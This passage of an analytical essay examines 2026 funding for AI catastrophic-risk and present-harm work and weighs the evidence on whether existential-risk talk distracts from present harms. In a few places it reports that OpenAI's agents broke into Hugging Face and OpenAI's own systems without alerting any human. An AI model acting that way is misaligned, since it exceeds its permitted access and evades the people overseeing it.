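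This scale of giving is new. Coefficient committed $168 million to AI work in 2024. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It directed just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so its AI grants in 2026 should roughly match its total giving the year before. It is also increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare, which suggests that the AI money has not simply come out of its other causes.

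Coefficient now has more trouble finding staff than money. The hiring post estimated that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and with one fewer hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter found this puzzling and named five safety organisations that could absorb more money immediately. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that some groups could use extra money well but not well enough to meet Coefficient's bar, while others were waiting for review.

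### How firm are the totals?

Several of the other figures are guesses. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", and Manifund estimated $250 million for the year. By November the foundation had not published a list of recipients. The August version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* listed $350 million for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, and the November version listed $200 million.

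Multi-year grants also inflate a single year's total. Coefficient's billion is a sum of commitments, including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Spread evenly, those two grants would come to about $58 million in the first year rather than the full $138 million.

Some money appears twice in Manifund's table. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work on AI safety and now makes grants of its own. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August and put about $2 million of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons, a new joint grant round. The table lists both the fund and the round. Manifund thinks such overlaps are too small to change the overall picture. That seems right, since the six smallest funders account for only 5% of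 the total.

Other funding is missing altogether. Coefficient's public database omits its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Manifund leaves out the computing time NVIDIA has promised for safety and security research in Britain, which the company values at $250 million over five years.

A cautious estimate of the 2026 total is about $1.44 billion, still two and a half times the 2025 total. That figure comes from cutting the OpenAI Foundation's figure to $130 million, holding Longview at its 2025 level, and assuming that $150 million of Coefficient's $1 billion goes to biosecurity after all.

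### Money for present harms

The largest comparable pledge on the other side comes from Humanity AI, a coalition that ten American foundations launched in October 2025. Its members include Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network. The coalition intends to spend $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, on democracy, education, culture, work and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's announcement. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes the aim as reducing wealthy AI developers' influence over how the technology evolves.

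The $500 million is split between grants that each member makes from its own budget, in at least one of the five areas, and a pooled fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. A foundation such as Mellon, which has long supported the humanities, might have made some of its grants anyway, so the amount of new money is probably smaller than the pledge.

The pooled fund has started slowly. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that the coalition had awarded $8 million and planned to award another $10 million later. Of the $8 million, ten organisations received $500,000 each. They include the AI Now Institute, for research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government; the Center for Democracy and Technology, for work on civil rights; and DAIR, the institute whose founder helped write the 2023 reply to the pause letter. The other $3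 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research group Data & Society that will host discussions in public libraries about how communities can influence AI.

On 10 September, Humanity AI (2026) opened applications for the other $10 million, for community-led projects in education, work, and the arts and humanities. This round excludes the coalition's security programme, which covers automated decisions about credit and lending, so a group that wanted to audit lenders' software for racial bias would have to present its proposal under one of the open areas or apply to a member foundation directly.

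Coefficient's single grant of $160 million for Resolution is more than all ten Humanity AI foundations together plan to spend in an average year. BlueDot's small grants to individuals and new projects had reached $9.15 million by 1 November, more than the pooled fund's first awards.

Several other large programmes fund useful applications of AI rather than efforts to prevent harm. The Gates Foundation has committed $1 billion to AI for health, education and small farmers, according to AP's *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*. Gates, the Ballmer Group and others also plan to spend $1 billion over 15 years on AI tools for public defenders, social workers and similar staff. If a better translation tool stops a clinic from misunderstanding a pregnant woman, it prevents a present harm, but it does nothing for someone rejected by a biased hiring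 tool. Counting these billions as spending on present harms would make that work look much better funded than it is.

### Grants that resist sorting

A grant's purpose can differ from its funder's motive. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund's finances, wants to reduce the risk of extinction, yet his priorities include liability laws and labelling requirements for AI. A liability law would help the family of a teenager harmed by a chatbot as well as the victims of a catastrophe. The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme covers biosecurity and model safety, but also AI's effects on young people, which are mostly a present harm.

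The problem also arises with Humanity AI. One of its $500,000 grants went to the Council on Foreign Relations to analyze the most consequential AI issues facing the United States and the world, which could easily include AI-assisted weapons.

Sorting grants by motive is simpler because funders usually state their motives. Sorting them by what the money buys is more useful for deciding what to fund next, but it would require reading thousands of grant descriptions and dividing many grants between categories. Manifund's totals mostly follow motive, so they overstate how much work is useful only against catastrophe.

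### Public money in Britain and the United States

Britain announced one of the year's clearest public packages in October 2026, days after governments and companies had taken websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the plan to such fears and to security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The security items in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) come to £415 million:

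- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute
- £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents for defence
- £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy

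The Treasury did not say what period the institute's £120 million covers, so an annual budget can't be calculated from it. The AI Economics Institute, which studies how AI affects jobs, productivity and living standards, will get £23 million over three years. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade body, puts the whole package at more than £700 million, including money for British AI companies and wider use of AI. None of the listed items pays for enforcing discrimination or data-protection law.

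The split between the two kinds of risk depends almost entirely on how the £130 million for cyber defence is classified. If it counts as protection against catastrophe, that side totals £415 million, against £23 million for research on jobs and the economy, or 18 to 1. But hackers already attack hospitals and banks. If the cyber money counts as work on present harms, the totals are £285 million and £153 million, less than 2 to 1. If the biosecurity money is also excluded, on the grounds that better disease surveillance would be worth having without AI, the present-harms side is larger.

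American spending on frontier testing is much smaller. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had $55 million for AI research and measurement that year, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that even before the October increase, Britain's institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

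Nearly everyone involved in the budget wants CAISI to have more money. The White House requested $28 million for fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered up to $15 million, part of it for research on securing AI chips and verifying their location. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law would provide $20 million a year, though he told a hearing that the true need was closer to $100 million.

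The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, received $435.4 million in fiscal 2026. The House committee proposed cutting that by about $55.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Republicans Propose $55 Million Funding Cut for EEOC* (2026). The same spring, it offered CAISI $5 million more for testing frontier models. This looks like the trade-off that critics of catastrophic-risk funding fear, but the EEOC cut was 11 times as large as CAISI's increase, so CAISI cannot explain most of it. The White House wanted more for both, and the EEOC requested $455.5 million.

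Both sums are small compared with spending on ordinary cyber defence. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) reports that the White House budget would also cut about $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian cyber-defence body. The cut is more than 40 times the $17 million increase the budget sought for CAISI. An administration could therefore claim to be spending more on AI risk while weakening the agency that would help a water utility recover from an AI-assisted attack.

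### One comparison, counted five ways

An analyst who wants a single ratio for 2026 could start by comparing Manifund's total with Humanity AI's annual average, then add American public bodies one at a time. The figures mix calendar and fiscal years. The cyber row uses only the $707 million that the White House wanted to cut, since the agency's full budget must be at least that large.

| What the analyst counts | Catastrophic risk | Present harms | Ratio |
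|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy only | $1,852m | $100m | 18.5 to 1 |
| Philanthropy, CAISI and an assumed 2% of the EEOC | $1,862m | $109m | 17 to 1 |
| Philanthropy, CAISI and the whole EEOC | $1,862m | $535m | 3.5 to 1 |
| The same, with cyber defence under catastrophic risk | $2,569m | $535m | 4.8 to 1 |
| The same, with cyber defence under present harms | $1,862m | $1,242m | 1.5 to 1 |

The 2% figure is invented, but the true share would have to be very large to change the second row much. At 10%, the ratio would still be 13 to 1. Adding the EEOC's whole budget would instead measure how much protection workers have against discrimination of any kind.

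The philanthropic ratio is also skewed against present harms, because it compares 13 funders with one coalition. If other foundations gave four times as much as Humanity AI, the present-harms total would be $500 million and the ratio would fall to 3.7 to 1, with donors still giving more to catastrophic risk.

Counting safety teams inside AI companies could change the ratio again. If the leading laboratories employed 1,000 people on catastrophic risk at a full cost of $1 million each, the philanthropy-only ratio would jump to 28.5 to 1. But the same companies also pay people to block sexual deepfakes and to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm. If they spent another $1 billion on that work, the ratio would drop to 2.6 to 1. These numbers are made up, but they show why any ratio for "AI safety spending" should specify whether it includes companies.

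Both sides' budgets are tiny compared with spending on AI itself. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and equipment, much of it for AI. A single American government pledge, described in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026), is about two and a half times the philanthropic spending that Manifund's funders and Humanity AI together expected in 2026, and 500 times CAISI's annual budget.

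### Who funds the funders?

Much of the money for catastrophic risk comes from a few technology fortunes. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz also gave $29 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn gave $34 million. Both men support Lightcone Commons as well. An organisation with grants from all three funders may therefore look as if it has three independent backers when it depends on two fortunes.

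In 2025, Coefficient supplied most of the money and the OpenAI Foundation supplied none, which gives little support to critics' long-held suspicion that warnings of catastrophe serve AI companies. But the foundation's expected $250 million would be 13% of the 2026 total. The foundation controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. It also plans to fund independent tests of AI models and new standards for the industry, and a harsh test result or a strict standard could lower the value of its own assets. AP (2026) reported that Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who heads the foundation's resilience programme, was still working for the company when the foundation announced his appointment. Publishing the list of grants would at least let outsiders check whether OpenAI's critics receive any.

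The foundation also gives to community groups. In December 2025, it awarded $40.5 million to more than 200 nonprofits (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits*, 2025). That was five times as much as Humanity AI's first pooled grants. Three months later, it pledged to make $1 billion in grants across all its programmes within a year (Beaty, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). A youth charity that relies on this money might hesitate to join a campaign against ChatGPT.

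Coefficient has its own conflicts of interest. It made an early grant to OpenAI. A commenter on the hiring post called the grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and urged Coefficient to explain publicly what had gone wrong. Coefficient also invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies while funding groups that lobby for AI policy. In October 2026 it said that it and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, by default donate their shares in such companies to the Against Malaria Foundation rather than keep them. That removes the most direct financial motive, though "by default" allows exceptions. Astralis has a stricter rule and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

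Independent donors can make outside scrutiny easier. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood Research was one of the two main outside groups OpenAI turned to after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Redwood has support from Coefficient Giving, so it does not need OpenAI's goodwill to pay its staff.

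The field's small size is also a problem, because the people who judge grants often know or work with those who receive them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now asks outside organisations for opinions on disputed grants. One of these organisations, FAR.AI, named the fund among its main supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. The fund's managers reply that the organisations can advise on grants but not approve or veto them.

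Governments take company money too. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in model credits for Britain's new biosecurity laboratory. Both also back the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million run by the AI Security Institute, which tests their models before release. This support gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, but it has still reported problems with their models. According to Transformer, both companies' published safety documents list several vulnerabilities found by the institute's testers and none found by CAISI, its American counterpart.

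The foundations behind Humanity AI also have conflicts of interest, though less obvious ones. Ford has a $16 billion endowment, and any endowment invested broadly in the stock market gains when technology companies do well. Mozilla promotes open-source software and has a subsidiary that shares data for training AI, and the coalition's open call favours projects that use open models over closed ones. This preference applies only when an AI model is central to the project, and it fits the coalition's stated aim of reducing a few companies' control. Still, it could steer grants towards one side of the ongoing policy dispute over open models, which are harder to withdraw if they turn out to be dangerous because anyone can download them.

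## Does attention to catastrophe take attention from present harms?

The best experiment on the distraction hypothesis found no consistent evidence that reading about existential risk makes ordinary readers less worried about present harms. Nobody seems to have run a good test on editors, legislators and grant-makers, who have to choose between subjects in a way that readers do not.

People who complain of distraction can mean different things. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick made the simplest complaint in a November 2026 interview, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026). Mollick thought it reasonable to worry about the apocalypse, but feared that the worry left no room to discuss jobs, schools or health care. On this view, attention to AI is more or less fixed, so time spent on extinction is lost to other topics even if the people raising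 the alarm are sincere and right.

A harsher complaint is that AI companies promote talk of catastrophe to keep regulators away from the products they already sell. Even if that is their motive, the tactic could fail, because frightened voters might demand more regulation of all AI, including those products.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different criticism in an October 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that the warnings could be "sincere but simply wrong", and also counterproductive. Whether the warnings are wrong depends on how large the risk is, which cannot be determined by counting headlines. If extinction is a serious possibility, moving attention towards it corrects a mistake.

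### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, gathered versions of the complaint from editorials, interviews and blog posts and rebuilt them as a formal argument. In slightly shortened form, it runs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - a. more hype about AI and more investment in it
   - b. technology executives dominate the public debate on AI policy, where they argue for self-regulation
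   - c. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks
   - d. political leaders aim their legislative proposals at possible future AI
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms AI causes today.

Conclusion: talk of existential risk distracts from dealing with those harms.

The paper examines whether each effect exists and whether talk of existential risk caused it. One of its seven authors, Risto Uuk, has a stake in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, though readers can check the paper's reasoning.

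Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this boom than warnings of catastrophe are. It excited investors and alarmed researchers at the same time, so investment and alarm could have risen together without either causing the other. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings added to the boom, but they may have, since an investor who hears that a technology might overpower humanity could well decide to invest in it.

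Executives are also prominent in the debate, but the causes of their prominence probably predate concern about AI catastrophe. Tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates too, and they usually played down the dangers of their products.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines how executives use their access, based on about 15 hours of testimony from six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Technology companies supplied the largest group of witnesses, although the paper gives the total number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16, including ten from industry, in another.

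Three themes recurred in the testimony: AI would bring enormous benefits, nobody could stop it, and American companies had to lead it. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that future tools might help with climate change and cancer, but admitted that current ones could not. Senators repeated such hopes with fewer qualifications. Leach concludes that this talk drew attention away from existing harms. If so, promises of future benefits drew away more attention than predictions of extinction did.

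Leach supports these themes with quotations rather than counts. Two of the six hearings dealt with journalism and election deepfakes, so present harms received some attention. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, asked for "precision regulation" of specific uses of AI instead of the technology itself. A legislature that followed this advice could still regulate hiring software, but would have a harder time regulating frontier models. An executive trying to steer senators from present harms towards future ones would recommend the opposite.

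The evidence that companies frame the debate around the future is mixed. Swoboda and colleagues note that Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. These two cases don't show how the whole industry behaves, but they suggest that companies worry about their reputations now and do not always welcome talk of danger.

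By 2026 the industry was openly divided. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, co-founded a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour AI regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. A critic could reply that an industry deliberately diverting attention from present harms would also issue grave warnings in public while running a well-funded campaign against regulation. We can't determine from public statements whether this is a strategy or a disagreement.

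The claim about politicians is the weakest of the four. Swoboda and colleagues challenge it by citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs, and California's laws on deepfakes. American states also passed far more laws on chatbots than on frontier models in 2026, which is further evidence against the claim.

The second premise assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that it need not, but concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias might have a safety team spend its time cleaning training data, which someone worried about losing control of AI might consider useless.

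Their criticisms weaken this argument but do not refute the distraction hypothesis, because distraction can occur without any of the four effects. If an editor dropped an investigation of a biased lending algorithm to make room for a feature on extinction, the public would learn less about a present harm, even with no change in the behavior of investors, executives or politicians.

### An experiment on 10,800 readers

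Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect individual opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice.

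Three of the groups read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read only about existential risks, a second about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the answers.

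Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In the first study, they rated capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. The researchers realised that this question mixed two things, so in the second study participants separately rated the likelihood that the outcome would occur within ten years and its impact if it did. The third study used all three measures.

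The table gives the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines, in points on the rating scale. The three studies tested 69 hypotheses in total, and a few would probably look significant by chance, so the adjusted p-values correct for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
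| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
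| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but not less capable of causing immediate harm. In the first study, they made people think it more capable of both. Whichever headlines they had read, participants in the third study rated immediate risks well above existential ones for how capable AI is of causing them and how likely they are, and about equal for impact.

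In the second study, people who had just read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, perhaps because bias seems less serious by comparison. This is the only result that looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment.

The third study did not replicate that result. It deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect on impact. This rules out a fall as large as 0.42 among the people sampled, but not a small one. The third study had no British participants, so it would have missed any effect specific to Britain.

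### Concern and salience

Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, which is how worried people say they are when asked, not salience, which is how high they rank an issue against others. A participant can rate both biased hiring software and extinction ten out of ten, because one rating doesn't limit the other. Editors, committee chairs and foundations have limited space, time and money, so choosing one subject leaves less for the rest.

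The first two studies did ask participants to rank outcomes, which is closer to an editor's choice, but the published test of the distraction hypothesis is based on the ratings. The experiments also showed people five headlines once, whereas an editor or a legislator's aide may hear about AI catastrophe every day for months, often from people they know. Survey participants also don't have to consider what rivals are covering, what voters will reward or what colleagues will agree to, as editors and aides do.

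Many Americans say they are worried about AI, but AI as Normal Technology reports that only about half a percent of people in Gallup's polls name AI, or the advance of computers and technology, as the most important issue. Politicians have little reason to act on a worry that voters rarely raise unprompted.

Because AI gets little attention, its dangers could compete harder for it, or a frightening story could have more room to draw attention from other subjects. In Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses two terms from economics for these possibilities. Worries are substitutes if more of one means less of the other, and complements if they rise together. His example of complements is police brutality and police faking evidence, because publicity about either makes people more suspicious of the police.

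Alexander could think of no other pair of causes whose supporters regularly accuse each other of distraction, and suspected that critics single out long-term AI risk because they find it silly. But some people argue that climate change campaigns have drawn effort away from air pollution, which already kills millions of people a year.

Narayanan once believed the distraction argument. After the experiments appeared, he said publicly that it had been a mistake, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction among individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, from distraction among the coalitions that lobby governments, which they did not test. He thought events had supported neither idea, because since 2023 campaigners on each side had often benefited from the other's work even while refusing to cooperate.

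### Indirect evidence from 2023

Grunewald (2023) made the fullest attempt to check whether attention to catastrophe takes institutions' attention from present harms, and Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on his analysis. Grunewald works on AI governance and is closer to the camp worried about catastrophe. He looked at five kinds of evidence from the months after the pause letter and the extinction statement, and called each weak on its own.

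Grunewald looked first at policy. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. The Bletchley summit was evidence on the other side because it focused on global dangers, although Grunewald thought that natural for an international meeting. The weakness of this evidence is that it doesn't show what policymakers would have done without the concern about catastrophe. An order that mentions bias might have done more about bias if its drafters had not also been thinking about bioweapons.

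Grunewald next used Google data to estimate how searches about existential risk affected searches for related topics, controlling for general interest in AI. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. For each standard deviation of interest in existential risk, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, and interest in copyright fell by about the same amount. These estimates depend on there being no hidden cause of both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year when a single product launch could prompt searches for all kinds of AI topics. Copyright is also a much broader subject than AI.

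Prominent critics of the warnings about extinction, such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers faster after the spring of 2023. The warnings could have caused this, since journalists covering them need someone to disagree. But more attention to the critics may not mean more attention to people affected by present harms, such as those denied loans by a lender's software.

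Funding held up too. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, its largest grant to the group until then, and gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years. But foundations often plan grants many months ahead, so these may have been in preparation before the extinction statement. We also can't tell from them how much either group would have received in a year with less public attention to AI risk.

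Grunewald last considered the parallel with environmental campaigning, where people seldom complain that climate change distracts from habitat loss, but did not find it very reassuring. Most people who care about one of these environmental problems also care about the other, which is not true of AI, and the argument over air pollution shows that people do sometimes make this complaint.

Given this evidence, a sudden collapse of interest in present harms is very unlikely. The evidence is much less informative about slow displacement because it covers only a few months. Grunewald came to think that the two sides would do better to argue about how large the risks are, because agreeing on that would resolve most of their dispute over distraction.

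### What policy documents leave out

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue that attention to catastrophe has already distracted policymakers from present harms. They sorted 167 academic papers on the risks of large AI models into 14 categories of harm. Bias and prejudice appeared in 71 papers, misinformation in 45, and extreme or catastrophic risks in only two. They say the Bletchley summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, both international efforts to agree on rules for advanced AI, instead concentrated on technical safety and speculative disasters, and neglected the exploitation of workers, the extraction of natural resources and the environmental harm from computing.

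They call the difference a "visibility gap", but they counted harms only in academic papers and did not code the governance documents in the same way. Their method also favoured some subjects. They began with a core set of papers they had chosen themselves, then added a database search that left out reports from outside academic publishing, where much of the early work on catastrophic risk appeared. The number of papers on a harm is also a poor guide to its size, since researchers can study biased chatbots today but can't observe an extinction.

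Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, analysed 684 proposed and adopted federal documents on AI, dating from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. A language model had classified each document by the risks it mentioned and by whether it set out specific measures against them. One document can mention several risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
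|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |

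The environment and working conditions rarely come up in these documents, as Domínguez Hernández and colleagues would expect. But AI that pursues its own goals, the fear behind most talk of extinction, is also rare, so it can hardly have crowded out the other two topics. Dangerous capabilities and mass harm come up more often than discrimination, but less often than privacy and fraud, which are also present harms.

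These totals show what officials and legislators wrote about, but not why. Because they combine all six years, they would look the same whether mentions of discrimination and weapons both grew steadily or mentions of discrimination fell after the spring of 2023 while mentions of weapons rose. Hung and colleagues also leave out general laws that apply to AI without naming it, such as those against job discrimination.

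### The Coxon resignation

A much sharper change in attention came on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote in a post that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within about a week the post had more than 170 million views, and CNN, CBS and Fox News had interviewed Coxon, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. At least two researchers had previously left OpenAI or Anthropic with similar warnings without attracting similar attention.

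Narayanan and Kapoor compare coverage of the resignation with coverage of that summer's hacking incidents. In the most serious incident, large groups of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and into OpenAI itself, without alerting any human. AI as Normal Technology describes "a smattering of headlines" about the hacks, orders of magnitude fewer than the resignation later received, but gives no counts. They think the contrast shows that the media give more coverage to existential risk than to better-grounded dangers, such as AI-assisted attacks that could disable much of the internet.

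Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the media's preference, but that doesn't show that one story displaced the other. The hacks had failed to become a big story before Coxon resigned, so the resignation cannot have displaced them. Narayanan and Kapoor's own simpler explanation is that hacks are in the news every day and this one did no known harm to ordinary people. The comparison is also little evidence about attention to discrimination or unsafe chatbots. Agents that attack their own developer's systems are evidence about loss of control, so the resignation and the hacks were about much the same fear.

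Each story may even have drawn attention to the other. Lambert (2026) argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that the hacks and AI's recent mathematical breakthroughs had made the public readier to listen, so news of a fairly ordinary resignation spread when news of earlier ones had not. The resignation then gave journalists a reason to return to the hacks, which Texas Public Radio described again in late September in a guide to the debate Coxon had set off.

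The salience of AI rose along with concern about it. The pollster David Shor, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, found that salience rose as much in one week as in the previous year, though AI still ranked 22nd of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. In the same update, 80% of voters thought it likely that AI would cause widespread job losses within ten years, and 64% thought it could threaten humanity's survival. A week of intense talk about extinction had evidently not stopped voters from worrying about jobs, as Mollick feared it might. But these percentages measure concern, and voters who expect to lose their jobs to AI may still not press their representatives about it.

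Lawmakers also began giving more time to catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz quotes a magazine report on Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence and used to struggle to get meetings in Congress. When Soares came to Washington to see one representative, about six members came through the room with urgent questions. This supports the distraction hypothesis only if they would otherwise have spent the time on present AI harms, such as those from hiring software, rather than on farm subsidies or fundraising calls. There is no record of what they would have done instead.

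The resignation also revived the charge of deliberate diversion. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that some supporters of faster AI development called it part of a coordinated plot to win regulations that would suit the biggest companies. Coxon said he made the decision to leave himself, then asked friends and people in the safety community for advice. Some of them quickly spread the message. That is ordinary campaigning, and the companies' responses differed. Anthropic's chief executive mostly agreed with Coxon, while Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Mowshowitz adds that AI companies discourage current employees from discussing existential risk in public, which would make little sense if the companies wanted to draw attention to it.

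### How to test institutions

A researcher could start with news coverage, which is a daily record of editors' choices. The main difficulty is that warnings of catastrophe and present harms often become news for the same reason, such as the release of a powerful new model. The researcher could address this by using chance differences in how much coverage warnings get. A warning that happens to come out on the day of a large earthquake will get less coverage than an equally striking one on a quiet day, for reasons unrelated to AI.

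A researcher could test this by collecting several dozen warnings about AI catastrophe, recording how much unrelated news competed with each for coverage, and counting stories about biased software, deepfakes and chatbot harm over the following two months. The count would need to skip the first week, because a large unrelated event, such as an earthquake, would push those stories out for a few days. If well-covered warnings led to fewer stories about present harms than poorly covered ones, the two concerns would be substitutes. If they led to more, the concerns would be complements. Counting all AI stories as well would show whether any extra coverage of present harms replaced other AI stories or news on other subjects.

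Testing whether attention to existential risk draws legislators away from present AI harms would require an experiment. Researchers could offer a briefing on existential risk to a randomly chosen half of legislative offices, and one on an unrelated subject, such as pensions, to the rest. Over the next six months they would count each legislator's bills, letters and hearing questions about present AI harms. If the two groups differed by more than chance would explain, the difference would come from the briefing.

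Congress is probably too small for this experiment. Suppose a typical member took two such actions in six months, with a standard deviation of three. With 535 members split into two groups, the experiment could reliably detect only a change of about 0.7 actions, more than a third of the total. Across the roughly 7,400 state legislators, it could detect a change of about 0.2, or a tenth. These numbers are invented, but state legislatures would allow a more precise test under any realistic assumptions, and they have also passed most of America's AI laws. Legislators in the same chamber talk to each other, so assigning whole chambers to one briefing or the other would be safer, though somewhat less precise.

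Foundations could run a smaller version by giving their reviewers a realistic set of proposals and a fixed budget. Half the reviewers would get a set that included a strong proposal on catastrophic risk, and the other half would get one that included an equally strong proposal on an unrelated subject. Funding either proposal would leave less money for the others, so the foundations could compare whether the catastrophic-risk proposal displaced work on AI discrimination more often than the unrelated one did.

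These designs would test whether attention to AI is fixed. They could not show that a company meant to divert attention, because a sincere warning and a cynical one might affect an editor in the same way. Evidence of intent would have to come from internal messages and lobbying records. Companies rarely publish these, but courts can sometimes force them to hand them over, and Florida's suit against OpenAI might produce some of these documents.

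## What is the case for dealing with present harms first?

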